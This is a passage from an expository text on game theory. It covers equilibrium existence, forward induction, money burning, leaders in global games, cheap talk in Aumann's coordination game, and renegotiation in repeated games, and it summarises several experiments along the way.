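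When *a* is positive, Carol and Dan both choose Right, and when it is negative, they both choose Left. Suppose Bob is more likely to choose Left. Ann then picks a positive number so that Carol's choice will probably differ from his. But Bob can predict this, so he should choose Right. The reverse argument applies if he is more likely to choose Right, so he must choose each with probability ½.

Ann's average payoff from any number other than zero is then −*a*², so she wants to be as close to zero as possible. At zero, Carol and Dan are indifferent. Ann will choose zero only if she is sure they will match, since otherwise she does better with a tiny positive or negative number. Because they choose independently, they are sure to match only if each picks a definite action after each of Bob's choices. Bob would then get 1 or −1 from Left and 2 or −2 from Right. His payoffs from Left and Right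 are never equal, so he would not randomise, and there is no equilibrium.

A coin toss that everyone can see solves the problem. If Ann chooses zero, Carol and Dan both go Left on heads and Right on tails. They always match, so Ann is content with zero. Bob gets 0 on average from either action, so he is willing to randomise. Robson and colleagues proved that public randomisation of this kind restores the existence of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in a large class of games.

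In *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves*, an earlier version of that work, Harris (1990) explains why a counterexample needs at least two players at each stage. A single follower can randomise over tied replies in any proportion, so Simon and Zame's result applies. A single leader can find an optimal choice if later play breaks ties suitably. Harris's example had three stages, with two gamblers, two greyhounds and two referees. It left open whether two stages would be enough, and the game with Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan shows that they are.

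Players can sometimes use a chance move within the game to coordinate, instead of the coin. He and Sun proved that an equilibrium exists without public randomisation if, broadly, no single outcome of a chance move has positive probability. Barelli and Duggan (2021), in *Subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with almost perfect information*, showed that adding a public coin to such a game creates no new equilibrium payoffs. The condition on chance moves matters even when players move one at a time. He and Sun cite a five-stage game by Erzo Luttmer and Thomas Mariotti that has no equilibrium, although the condition fails after only one history.

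### Several followers

When several followers observe the leader's commitment *x* and then choose simultaneously, the leader faces a set of equilibria among them, *E*(*x*), instead of a set of best replies, *BR*(*x*). The optimistic and pessimistic values keep the same form, with *E*(*x*) in place of *BR*(*x*). Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, use these two values as the tightest limits on what the leader can expect without knowing which equilibrium the followers will play. They do not assume that the followers would agree on the leader's best or worst equilibrium.

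The lower limit, or pessimistic value, is easy to compute with one follower but much harder with several. If the followers never randomise, the optimistic value is still easy. A computer goes through their combinations of actions and finds the best commitment that makes each one an equilibrium. For the pessimistic value, it must also ensure that no combination worse for the leader is an equilibrium. In each of those worse combinations, at least one follower must want to switch to another action, and the number of ways to arrange this grows very quickly.

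Coniglio and colleagues proved that the pessimistic problem is NP-hard with two followers. With three or more, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. The leader may again have no optimal commitment, because she can approach the best value but not reach it. If the followers can randomise, the optimistic problem becomes hard too.

More followers can also make commitment a disadvantage. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, found that most of their conclusions about two-player games fail with three or more players. Suppose, for example, that two friends want to meet at either the beach or the park. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't, and neither cares about anything else. An ice cream seller also chooses one of the two places, and earns 1 if at least one friend is there.

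If all three choose at the same time, the friends may both go to the beach, both go to the park, or each choose at random with equal probability. In the first two equilibria, the seller joins them and earns 1. In the third, the friends go to different places half the time, and one of them is then certain to be where the seller is. When they go to the same place, the seller is there half the time. The seller therefore earns ¾ on average.

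Now suppose the seller first commits to going to the beach with probability *p*, and the friends see *p*. They can meet wherever the seller is less likely to be. This is an equilibrium between them because neither gains by going elsewhere alone. The seller then earns the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is at most ½. The friends can use *p* to coordinate, and the seller can no longer respond to where they go.

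The seller's best equilibrium with commitment is at least as good for her as her best equilibrium in the simultaneous game, because she can commit to the strategy she would have used there and the friends can still respond as they would have. But the friends may play a different equilibrium that is worse for her. Like the equilibria in the battle of the sexes, these other equilibria do not depend on ties, so she cannot remove them by changing *p* slightly. If she could keep her location secret until the friends had chosen, she would earn at least ¾ in every equilibrium.

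## Reading the leader's choice as evidence of what comes next

The ice cream seller's commitment let the two friends avoid her. Followers can also treat a leader's choice as a clue to what she will do next, which can help the leader.

Forward induction is reasoning from a player's past choice to that player's future ones. In the battle of the sexes with an outside option, Ann stays out for a sure 2 if she expects both players to choose Stravinsky, and goes in if she expects both to choose Bach, which is worth 3 to her. If Bob sees her go in, he can infer that she must be planning to choose Bach, because she has given up 2 and Stravinsky could bring her at most 1. He should then choose Bach as well. If Ann expects him to reason this way, she should go in and collect 3.

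Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced the idea in 1986. Eric van Damme discussed the game with these payoffs in 1989, as Balkenborg and Nagel recount in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (2015). The argument removes one strategy at a time, and each step needs its own assumption.

| Strategy removed | Reason | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes in and chooses Stravinsky | It pays her at most 1, and staying out pays 2 | Ann is rational and these are her true payoffs |
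| Bob chooses Stravinsky if Ann goes in | It now pays him 0, and Bach pays 1 | Bob takes her move as deliberate and still thinks her rational |
| Ann stays out | It pays 2, and going in for Bach pays 3 | Ann expects Bob to reason in this way |

Only the equilibrium with Bach survives. The argument works because the payoff Ann gives up by going in lies between her payoffs in the two pure equilibria. If staying out were worth only 0.9, she might go in planning to attend either concert, and Bob would learn nothing from her choice.

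If Bob had the sure 2 instead, the same reasoning would lead to Stravinsky, although the subgame would be identical. Forward induction therefore conflicts with a principle that Balkenborg and Nagel call subgame consistency, under which identical subgames have identical solutions. Someone who accepts that principle solves the subgame first and ignores how the players got there. By the time Bob chooses, the 2 no longer affects anyone's payoff. Defenders of forward induction reply that the 2 Ann gave up still affects what Bob should believe about her.

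### When the move may be a slip

The second assumption is the most open to dispute. In an example of Battigalli's, Ann first chooses *l* or *r*, and then she and Bob move simultaneously. After *l*, one of Bob's actions is better for him whatever Ann does, and her best response to it gives her 3. After *r*, each player has three actions, but one of Ann's and then one of Bob's can be eliminated as never worth playing. These remain:

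| | Bob: *w* | Bob: *m* |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: *n*** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |
| **Ann: *c*** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Bob sees *r* and reasons by forward induction, he concludes that Ann gave up 3 because she is aiming for 4. He expects *c* and plays *w*, so Ann does well to choose *r*.

Continuation rationalizability allows surprises to be slips, so Bob can instead think that Ann expected him to play *m* after *r*, meant to choose *l* for that reason, and chose *r* by mistake. She would then continue with *n*, her best reply to *m*, and Bob should play *m*. If Ann expects him to read her move this way, she is right to choose *l*. Both first moves remain rational, and the interpretation of a surprise now affects the path of play as well as the plans for unreached points.

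Bob cannot tell from the payoffs which interpretation is correct. A slip is a plausible explanation for a wrong key pressed on a computer, but less so for a factory that took two years to build.

The two interpretations agree when the follower has only one sensible response. If Ann unexpectedly chose Down in the sequential duopoly, Bob might wonder why, but Right would still be his best response. Battigalli notes that all versions of rationalizability coincide in such leader-follower games. Forward induction is used to select among equilibria, so it is not needed when the subgame after the unexpected choice has only one.

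### Burning money, or being able to

*Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) extends the argument. Suppose Ann's favourite concert is worth 5 to her and 1 to Bob, Bob's favourite is worth 1 to her and 5 to him, and there is no outside option. Before they choose a concert, Ann can publicly burn 2 units of her payoff.

If Ann burned 2 and then chose Stravinsky, she would get at most −1, whereas choosing Stravinsky without burning anything would have given her at least 0. So if Bob sees her burn the 2, he should expect her to choose Bach and choose it too, which leaves her with 3. If she burns nothing, she has passed up a sure 3, and Stravinsky would give her at most 1, so Bob should again expect Bach. Ann therefore gets 5 without burning anything, because she had the option to burn.

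Ben-Porath and Dekel proved that this works in any finite two-player game where the player who can burn has one outcome she prefers to all others, and the other player's part in it is his only best reply to hers. She must be able to burn in steps smaller than the gap between her best and second-best payoffs. Being able to burn only one fixed amount may not be enough. In one of their games, both players get 90 if they coordinate on one action, 72 if they coordinate on the other, and 0 otherwise. Ann can guarantee herself 40 by randomising and burning nothing, so burning clearly signals the first action only if she burns at least 32. But that leaves her with at most 58, which is less than 72, so if she burns nothing she could still be aiming for 72.

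When the player can burn any of several amounts, the inference can proceed in stages. Burning 33 makes sense only if she is aiming for 90, which would leave her with 57. Burning 16 and then settling for 72 would leave her with 56, so burning 16 must also be a sign that she is aiming for 90, which would leave her with 74. Burning nothing and getting 72 is now worse than burning 16, so even a player who burns nothing must be aiming for 90.

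People seldom burn money before a negotiation, but they do take other costly actions, such as buying education. In Ben-Porath and Dekel's example, a worker can buy education before bargaining with a firm, and in the bargaining both name a wage at the same time. The worker is worth 2 to the firm if able and 1 if not, and education costs the less able worker twice as much. The bargaining alone has equilibria at many different wages. A version of forward induction leaves only one outcome, in which the less able worker buys no education and earns 0.9, and the able worker buys one unit and earns 1.9. Wages move in steps of 0.1, so each worker earns just one step less than they are worth to the firm.

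The argument fails if the other player can signal in reply. Suppose Ann again has an outside option worth 2, but Bob can burn 2 after she goes in. If he does, he must be hoping for Stravinsky, since Bach would leave him with −1. Ann has not yet chosen a concert, so she should switch to Stravinsky. Bob ends up with 3, compared with 1 if he had accepted her signal, and Ann gets 1. She foresees this and stays out. If both players can burn money in turn, whoever burns last has the advantage.

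Ann's signal is open to objection because it concerns an action she can still change. Ben-Porath and Dekel contrast this with signals about facts the sender can't control, such as a worker's ability, where it would be pointless for the receiver to object.

### Experiments with outside options

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, offered one of the two players an outside option before the game. The option changed how people played, but the experimenters found "only limited support" for forward induction. Offering the option to only one player also singles her out, which can make her favourite equilibrium a focal point, an outcome that players expect one another to choose because it stands out. An option too poor for anyone to take would single her out as well, although turning it down would give no evidence of her plans.

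Bob may also choose Bach for a third reason, which is to return the favour Ann did him by going in, if he gets less when she stays out than when both choose Bach. Shahriar removed this motive in *The Power of An Outside Option that Generates a Focal Point* and found that the focal point became stronger. Forward induction did better in *An Experimental Test of the Robustness and the Power of Forward Induction* (2013). The prediction held up both when the first-stage asymmetry between the players lay in the payoffs and when it arose from their own choices in a game that began fully symmetric.

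Some people do reason this way. Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward induction*, asked players for detailed reports of their thinking. Many understood the argument very well, and those players' choices tended to fit it.

Behaviour that fits forward induction can have a simpler cause, however. In *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games* (1996), groups first settled on equilibria that were worse for everyone than other available ones. They moved to better equilibria when playing carried a fee large enough to turn the original ones into losses. When the fee was optional, this fitted forward induction, because nobody would choose to pay to lose money. But coordination also improved when everyone had to pay, and a player's plans can't be inferred from a compulsory payment. People may simply expect one another to avoid losses.

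Balkenborg and Nagel tested a game in which an equal division competes with the forward induction outcome. Two players divide 12 points by simultaneously choosing between a 6–6 split and a 9–3 split in the first player's favour. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Half the time, at random, the first player can instead take an outside option that gives them 7 points and the other player 4. A first player who turns down 7 can only be aiming for 9, so forward induction predicts that players will enter and agree on 9–3.

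In 1989 and 1990, 154 students in Bonn played in 50-round sessions. When the outside option was available, first players took it 88% of the time, and fewer than 2% of these games ended at 9–3. The table compares play after a first player turned the option down with play when there was no outside option.

| | After turning down the option | No option available |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose 9–3 | 57% | 11% |
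| Second player chose 9–3 | 18% | 4% |
| Both chose 6–6 | 38% | 86% |
| Both chose 9–3 | 13% | 1% |
| No agreement | 49% | 14% |

Turning down the option shifted both players towards 9–3, as forward induction suggests, but the second players shifted far too little to make turning it down worthwhile. Trying for 9 beats a sure 7 only if the other player agrees more than 7/9 of the time, or about 78%. At the observed rate of 18%, it would have earned about 1.6 points on average.

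The first step of the argument also failed often. In 43% of the cases where first players gave up 7 points, they then chose a split that could give them at most 6. Some may have preferred an equal division to having more than the other player, so a second player could not safely infer that a first player who entered was aiming for 9–3. Second players care about fairness too, and Balkenborg and Nagel calculate that entering to get 9 is not worthwhile if more than two-ninths of them would rather get nothing than accept 3 against 9. They cite an estimate from ultimatum games that puts this share at 40 to 70%.

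Fairness may explain why forward induction fared worse here than in some experiments with the ordinary battle of the sexes, where neither equilibrium is an equal split. A player who thought the other equally likely to choose either split would also have taken the outside option of 7, so that choice alone does not show that players solved the subgame in isolation.

### A leader who knows more than her followers

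Forward induction helped Bob because Ann still had to choose a concert. A leader who sets an example may have no further move. Her choice then shows that she expects the followers to join her, but each follower still has to guess what the others will do. Her choice can help them coordinate, though, if she knows something they don't.

Kyriazis and Lou (2023), in *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, studied a leader with two or more followers who all want the same thing. Each player decides whether to invest. Staying out pays 0, and investing pays

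θ + *A* − 1,

where θ measures how favourable conditions are and *A* is the share of the other players who invest. The leader goes first and cannot reverse her decision. The followers see it and then choose simultaneously.

Suppose there are two followers and everyone knows that θ is 0.3. If the leader stays out, so do the followers, because each would lose 0.2 even if both invested. If she invests, the followers' subgame has two pure equilibria. In one, both join her and all three get 0.3. In the other, neither joins, because a follower who joined alone would lose 0.2, and the leader loses 0.7. She can therefore invest or stay out in a subgame perfect equilibrium, depending on which of these two would follow if she invested.

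Suppose that only the leader knows θ. Each follower has a private estimate, *x* = θ + σε, where ε is a random error with a standard normal distribution and σ sets its size. Games with private estimates like these are called global games. When all players move at once, the uncertainty often leaves a single equilibrium. A player with a very low estimate stays out, and one with a very high estimate invests, whatever the others do. Players with slightly less extreme estimates take this into account, which determines their choices too, and repeating the argument extends it to the estimates in between.

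When a well-informed leader invests, she rules out the lower extreme, because she would never invest if θ were below 0. Every follower then knows that θ is positive, however low his own estimate. Kyriazis and Lou found that the followers' estimates must be imprecise enough for the efficient outcome to be the only rationalizable one. In that case, the leader invests whenever θ is positive, and the followers copy her. If their estimates are too accurate, they may rationally stay out, and the leader may stay out too for fear that they will.

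A formula in an earlier draft, *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2022), helps to explain why accurate information can do harm. Suppose a follower's own estimate of θ is exactly 0 and he believes the leader invests whenever θ is positive. After seeing her invest, he expects θ to be about 0.8σ. With two followers, he should join if that expected value is more than half the probability that the other follower stays out. If σ is 0.5, he expects θ to be about 0.4 and should join unless he thinks the other is more than 80% likely to stay out. With more accurate information, such as a σ of 0.01, he expects θ to be only 0.008, and a 2% chance that the other stays out is enough to deter him.

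The danger comes from mismatched expectations. According to the 2022 draft, only one equilibrium has every player investing when their estimate exceeds some cut-off, and it is efficient. If followers with low estimates held back, the leader would invest only in better conditions. Her investment would then be stronger evidence, so those followers should invest too. But if they do not realise that she has become more cautious, they will treat her investment as weaker evidence than it is. Rationality alone does not rule out this mistake when their information is precise.

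The results also hold when the leader, like the followers, has only a noisy estimate of θ, provided that her noise and theirs satisfy a certain condition. In that case, some inefficiency remains even when the outcome is unique. Kyriazis and Lou warn against concluding that leaders should keep followers uninformed, since in many situations a leader wants to learn from what followers know.

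## Agreeing in advance how each subgame will be played

The players could talk before the game and agree on a continuation profile, which specifies the equilibrium that will follow each choice the leader might make. If they all believe the agreement, the follower no longer has to guess from the leader's choice which equilibrium to play, and the set of payoffs *V*(*a*) that could follow a choice *a* shrinks to a single number, *v*(*a*). The leader then only has to find the choice with the highest *v*(*a*).

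Unless someone outside the game enforces it, the agreement has to specify an equilibrium in every subgame. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a joint project in which Susan and Roberto choose at the same time how hard to work. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Suppose Susan can first turn the project down and take a sure 6.5. She would accept the project if she could expect both of them to work hard, and Roberto may well promise to. But each of them does better by not working hard, whatever the other does, so Susan should expect 6 and decline. The agreement must specify an equilibrium even in subgames that the player who moves first avoids, as any subgame perfect equilibrium does.

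The leader's payoff depends on who writes the profile. In the earlier example with choices A to D, a leader who wrote it would choose A and get 5. Followers who wanted her to choose C would specify the equilibria that are worst for her after A and B, which leaves her with 3, the payoff she can guarantee herself. Both profiles consist entirely of equilibria, so both meet the requirement.

### Promises and reasons to lie

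Cheap talk is communication that does not directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to anything. Allowing it does not remove any equilibrium, because players can always ignore what they hear. Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language rarely do this. They start from the literal meaning of a statement and ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. For a statement about the speaker's own plans, they apply two tests. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

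Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and the town has three equally good restaurants. If Susan says "I'm off to the second one", her statement passes both tests, because she wants Roberto to believe it only if she is going there, and if he believes it, she wants to go. A promise to work hard on the joint project fails both tests, because she would like him to believe it whatever she plans to do, and she would rather not keep it.

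Aumann devised a game in which a promise passes only the first test. Two players choose *c* or *d* at the same time.

| | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| ***c*** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| ***d*** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both (*c*, *c*) and (*d*, *d*) are equilibria, and both players prefer the first. An agreement on *c* is self-enforcing in the usual sense, since each player wants to keep it if the other does. But a player who intends to play *d* would also promise *c*, because that player gets 8 if the other plays *c* and only 7 if the other plays *d*. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann concluded that the listener learns nothing from the promise about what the speaker will do, so the agreement doesn't make the players any surer of each other.

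Each player needs to be very sure that the other will choose *c* before choosing it too. If the other player chooses *c* with probability *q*, then *c* gives an expected payoff of 9*q* and *d* gives 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*), so *c* is better only if *q* is above 7/8. A player who has no idea what the other will do should choose *d*. Game theorists call (*d*, *d*) the risk-dominant equilibrium for this reason. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Selten published a theory of equilibrium selection that gave priority to equilibria better for everyone. Harsanyi later wrote that Aumann's argument had persuaded him to rely on risk dominance alone.

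Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would still do "a good deal" to bring the players to *c*. If the speaker expects the listener to believe the promise, she does best to keep it, because 9 is more than 8. An honest speaker and a trusting listener are therefore consistent with each other, and so are an uninformative speaker and a listener who ignores her. Farrell had also suggested that it matters whether the speaker chooses her action before or after talking. Someone who has already chosen *d* has an obvious motive to say *c*, but someone who speaks before deciding may be thinking about how to make *c* work.

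### Two experiments on Aumann's game

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both ideas with 252 people in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with changing partners, and in most sessions a randomly chosen member of each pair first marked an intended action on a slip of paper for the other to read. There were three versions of the payoffs, including Aumann's game with every number multiplied by ten. Some groups played a prisoner's dilemma instead, a game like the joint project in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. In the last row of the table, *c* stands for cooperating.

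| | Senders who promised *c* | Pairs who both played *c* |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 16% |
| Sender promises, then chooses | 95% | 86% |
| Sender chooses, then promises | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, promise first | 79% | 2% |

In the version with Aumann's payoffs, 77 of 90 pairs reached the better equilibrium when the promise came before the sender's choice. People were not simply honouring what they had written, since in the prisoner's dilemma only about one in ten of the senders who promised to cooperate did so. When senders had to choose before writing, two of the six groups played *c* almost throughout, two soon settled on *d*, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. On Charness's strictest statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from play without messages.

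A similar experiment in Manchester had the opposite result. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), Clark, Kay and Sefton had both players announce their intentions simultaneously by computer. In their version of Aumann's game, the payoffs were 1,000 each for (*c*, *c*), 700 each for (*d*, *d*), and 900 for *d* against *c*, which left the *c* player with nothing. Both players promised *c* on 130 occasions, but both kept the promise on only 32. In a control game, a player who chose *d* earned 800 whatever the other player did, and so had no reason to lie about planning *d*. Both players kept 137 of the 148 agreements on *c* in that game. Without messages, players behaved much the same in both games, mostly choosing *d*, so the difference came from how they treated the promises.

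In both cities, people responded sensibly to how the others behaved. In Manchester, players kept a mutual promise of *c* only about half the time, so after such a promise playing *c* earned about 500 points on average and playing *d* about 800. In Barcelona, 94% of senders who promised *c* first and chose afterwards kept the promise, so it was worthwhile to trust them. Charness also ran the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona with one-way written messages, and 84% of pairs reached the better equilibrium. The payoffs therefore cannot explain the difference between the cities. Two-way announcements, computer messages and different expectations among the students might explain it, but Charness could not tell which.

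Even fully credible talk may lead to the worse equilibrium. Clark and colleagues tried a third game in which a player who intends *d* prefers the other to choose *d* as well, so nobody gains by lying. Each player still earned 900 if both chose *d* and 1,000 if both chose *c*. The players announced *d* about half the time. They kept 21 of their 22 agreements on *d* and 18 of their 25 agreements on *c*. Most of the remaining announcements conflicted, and the players then usually chose *d*.

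### When the players want different agreements

In the battle of the sexes, "I'm going to hear Bach" and "I'm going to hear Stravinsky" each pass Farrell and Rabin's two tests. If only Ann can speak, she announces Bach and Bob goes along. If both speak at once and each names their own favourite, the announcements leave them no closer to coordinating. Farrell and Rabin cite a result of Rabin's that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least the payoff from the other's favourite equilibrium in every plausible outcome (1 each in the concert game), because at worst a player gives in and says "You choose."

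Ann's first move can then depend on who speaks. Suppose again that she can stay out for a sure 2, and that only Bob can speak before she decides. If he announces Stravinsky and she believes him, she stays out. If Bob gets nothing when she stays out, he should announce Bach, because 1 is the most he can get from a profile that makes her willing to enter. A follower who proposes the continuation profile therefore has to consider the leader's alternatives.

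People can also coordinate without speaking. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people should go to meet in New York if they had forgotten to arrange a place. The leading focal point at the time was Grand Central Station. A background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize, which Schelling shared with Aumann, places this work in the context of the nuclear arms race, where the two sides had both common and conflicting interests.

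Farrell and Rabin find the emphasis on silent coordination surprising, because two people with a problem like this can usually talk. A focal point may also be a poor choice. If Susan and Roberto's town has a bad restaurant at its only railway station, they may both think of it and get 1 each, when a short conversation would have got them 3. But a convention helps when the players' interests differ, because it leaves them nothing to argue about. A convention such as "whoever moves first gets the better share" can also cover more subgames than an explicit agreement, because it selects an equilibrium even in ones that nobody thought to discuss.

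### Rewards and punishments made of equilibria

So far, the agreement has only selected among equilibria of a subgame. It can also support behaviour at an earlier stage that would not be an equilibrium by itself. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, illustrates this with a game that two players play twice, seeing the first result before they play again. With the actions renamed *C*, *D* and *P*, the payoffs each time are:

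| | *C* | *D* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***C*** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| ***D*** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| ***P*** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two players played only once, the pure equilibria would be (*D*, *D*) and (*P*, *P*). Both would prefer (*C*, *C*), but either one would then switch to *D* to get 5.

Now suppose they agree to play *C* first, then *D* if both complied and *P* if anyone did not. The second stage consists of nine subgames, one for each result of the first, and the agreement specifies an equilibrium in all of them. Adding the later payoffs to the earlier ones gives these totals for the whole game:

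| | *C* | *D* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***C*** | 7, 7 | 1, 6 | 1, 1 |
| ***D*** | 6, 1 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| ***P*** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player who deviates from *C* to *D* gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the second stage, so (*C*, *C*) is now an equilibrium of the first stage. If later payoffs count for less, (*C*, *C*) remains an equilibrium as long as a point in the second stage is worth at least half a point in the first. With ten stages and the same rule, the players can choose *C* nine times and *D* once, and each receives an average payoff of 3.9 per stage.

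This works only because the last stage has more than one equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated twenty times, nobody cooperates in the last round whatever happened before, so by backward induction nobody cooperates in any earlier round either.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that such agreements can support a wide range of payoffs. Under weak conditions, a long enough repeated game has subgame perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come as close as one likes to any feasible combination that gives each player at least what the others cannot stop that player from getting. The main condition is that each player has two equilibria of the single-stage game that give that player different payoffs. In a later restatement, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) split the game into a long early part and an end-game that prevents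 the unravelling. If the last ten rounds consist of *D* or *P* depending on earlier behaviour, a player who deviates just before them loses 20, far more than anyone could gain by deviating. In earlier rounds, the players can also punish a deviator with play that is bad for that player in the rounds that follow. The longer the game, the less the end-game affects the average payoffs.

Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, weakened the requirement on equilibrium payoffs. It can be enough for one player to have two different equilibrium payoffs at first. The threat of the lower payoff can make that player choose actions that are not otherwise in their interest. Those actions may create a reward and a punishment for a second player, and so on through the group.

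These theorems make agreement more important, because a game with two equilibria per stage can have a vast number of equilibria when repeated, some close to the best possible average and others close to the worst. Aumann's doubt also applies to promises to cooperate in repeated games. In Ray's game, a player who secretly plans *D* in the first stage still wants the other to play *C*. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms that share a market year after year. "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine" may describe an equilibrium, but each firm would like its rival to cut output even if it plans to cheat. They would not conclude that such talk is harmless, since antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices and they think the experimental evidence generally supports the law.

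### Talking again after a breach

Suppose the players in Ray's game agree on the plan, and one of them plays *D* in the first stage. They are now supposed to play *P* and get 1 each. But the first stage is over, and playing *D* is also an equilibrium, which gives them 3 each. If they can talk again, they have good reason to ignore the breach and play *D*.

A player who foresees this will not be afraid to deviate, since deviating yields 5 + 3 = 8 and complying yields 7. *C* is therefore no longer an equilibrium of the first stage. The players end up playing *D* twice and getting 6 each, which is 1 less than they would get without a second chance to talk. LSE's *Variations on Repeated Games*, a lecture handout, describes the problem as a difference between individual and collective credibility, because neither player would abandon the punishment alone but they would agree to abandon it together.

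The objection depends on the second conversation succeeding. In this game it probably would, because a proposal to play *D* passes both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. A player who secretly planned *P* would get 1 if the other also played *P* and 0 if the other played *D*, so would not want the other to believe the proposal. But if the second stage were Aumann's game, with (*d*, *d*) as the punishment, a player who had just broken one promise would be promising to play *c*, and would want the other to believe it whether or not it was true. If Aumann is right about such promises, the second conversation could fail and leave the punishment in place.

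Renegotiation-proof equilibrium rules out punishments that the players would jointly abandon. For two players, Ray defines it by working back from the last stage. Let *R*₀ be the set of payoff pairs from equilibria of a single stage, leaving out any pair that another equilibrium improves on for both players. For a set *R* of possible later payoffs, let φ(*R*) be everything the players can support in a game one stage longer if all their rewards and punishments come from *R*. Let ω remove any pair that another pair in the set improves on for both. Then, for each additional stage,

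*R*ₜ₊₁ = ω(φ(*R*ₜ)).

In Ray's game, *R*₀ contains only (3, 3). The second stage is therefore played the same way whatever happens in the first, and the players can't use it to reward or punish first-stage play. The first stage has to be an equilibrium by itself, and the best one is (*D*, *D*). The same is true with three stages or a hundred. The ten-stage plan with an average of 3.9 is subgame perfect, but the players would renegotiate its punishments, which leaves them with an average of 3.

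A punishment can survive renegotiation if the players disagree about whether to drop it. Take the concert game, played twice, and add a third option that gives each player 4 if both choose it. A player who picks a concert when the other takes this option gets 4.5, and the other gets 0. The players agree to take the new option in the first stage and then toss a coin between Bach and Stravinsky, which gives each of them 2 on average. If Ann deviates in the first stage, they go to Stravinsky, and if Bob does, they go to Bach. A deviator gains 0.5 in the first stage and loses 1 on average in the second. Ann would like to renegotiate after her own deviation, but Bob refuses because he is about to get 3, his best equilibrium payoff.

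Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that as the number of stages grows, the renegotiation-proof payoffs approach either a single point or a connected part of the efficient frontier. The efficient frontier is the set of outcomes where no change could make everyone better off. In Ray's game, the payoffs approach a single point, which is inefficient.

Renegotiation can also make players cooperate in some periods and not in others. In another of Ray's examples, a lender decides how much to lend in each period and which of two projects the borrower may invest in. The lender cares only about repayment, and the borrower earns more from the first project. Suppose interest is 10% and default carries a penalty of 110. In the last period, the borrower will pay back at most 110, so the loan can be at most 100. Suppose the second project would earn the borrower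 22 less on a loan of that size. In the second-to-last period, the lender can then threaten to insist on the second project in the last period if the borrower defaults. The lender loses nothing by carrying out this threat, so it has no reason to renegotiate. The borrower will therefore pay back up to 132, and the loan can be as large as 120.

But suppose the second project can absorb only 110. In the period with the larger loan, punishing the borrower would mean lending less, which also hurts the lender, so both would rather drop the punishment. The lender therefore has no credible threat one period earlier, and the loan is back to 100. Counting from the end, the loans are 100, 120, 100, 120 and so on, even though nobody ever defaults.

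In *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov (2025) models the renegotiation procedure itself and finds that it leaves essentially one outcome in a class of two-player games. In that outcome, each player's payoff is proportional to what that player could gain by deviating from cooperation.

### Agreements among some of the players

With three or more players, a smaller group may make its own arrangement. In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a test of whether an equilibrium can withstand this. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) explains that a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group of players could make a self-enforcing agreement to depart from it. The agreement has to be self-enforcing because members of the group could otherwise betray one another. In a single round of Ray's game, both players would gain by moving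 together from *D* to *C*, but each would then go back to *D*, so (*D*, *D*) is coalition-proof.

In the example of the two friends and the ice cream seller, coalition-proofness rules out the equilibrium in which the friends choose a place at random, because they could agree to meet at the beach and neither would want to break the agreement. But the test does not determine where they meet.

Agreements like this are a problem for a leader who writes the continuation profile herself. If she names her favourite equilibrium and another is better for all the followers, they can switch to it after she has moved, when she can no longer respond. The test, however, assumes that such agreements work. It rules out (*d*, *d*) in Aumann's game because both players could agree on *c*, but Clark and colleagues found that most pairs who made that agreement did not keep it.

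Rasmusen gives a game in which the first move depends on when the players can talk. Smith can end the game with 10 for each player or let Jones move. If we ignore an option that Jones would never take, Jones can then end the game with 20 each or start a coordination game. The coordination game has two equilibria, one worth 1 to each player and the other worth 2 to Smith and 30 to Jones.

Before the game, both players would like to agree on the coordination-game equilibrium worth 1 each, because Jones would then take the 20 and Smith could safely let him move. But if Jones started the coordination game anyway, both would prefer the other equilibrium, which gives Jones 30 and Smith 2. If they can talk at that point, they will switch to it. Jones would therefore start the coordination game, so Smith ends the game at once. Rasmusen expects 20 each if the players can talk only before the game,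 and thinks 10 each becomes more plausible if they can talk throughout.

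## Binding commitments made before the game

In Rasmusen's game, Smith ends play at once because he cannot trust Jones to avoid the coordination game. If Jones could bind himself in advance not to start it, Smith would let him move, and both would get 20 instead of 10.

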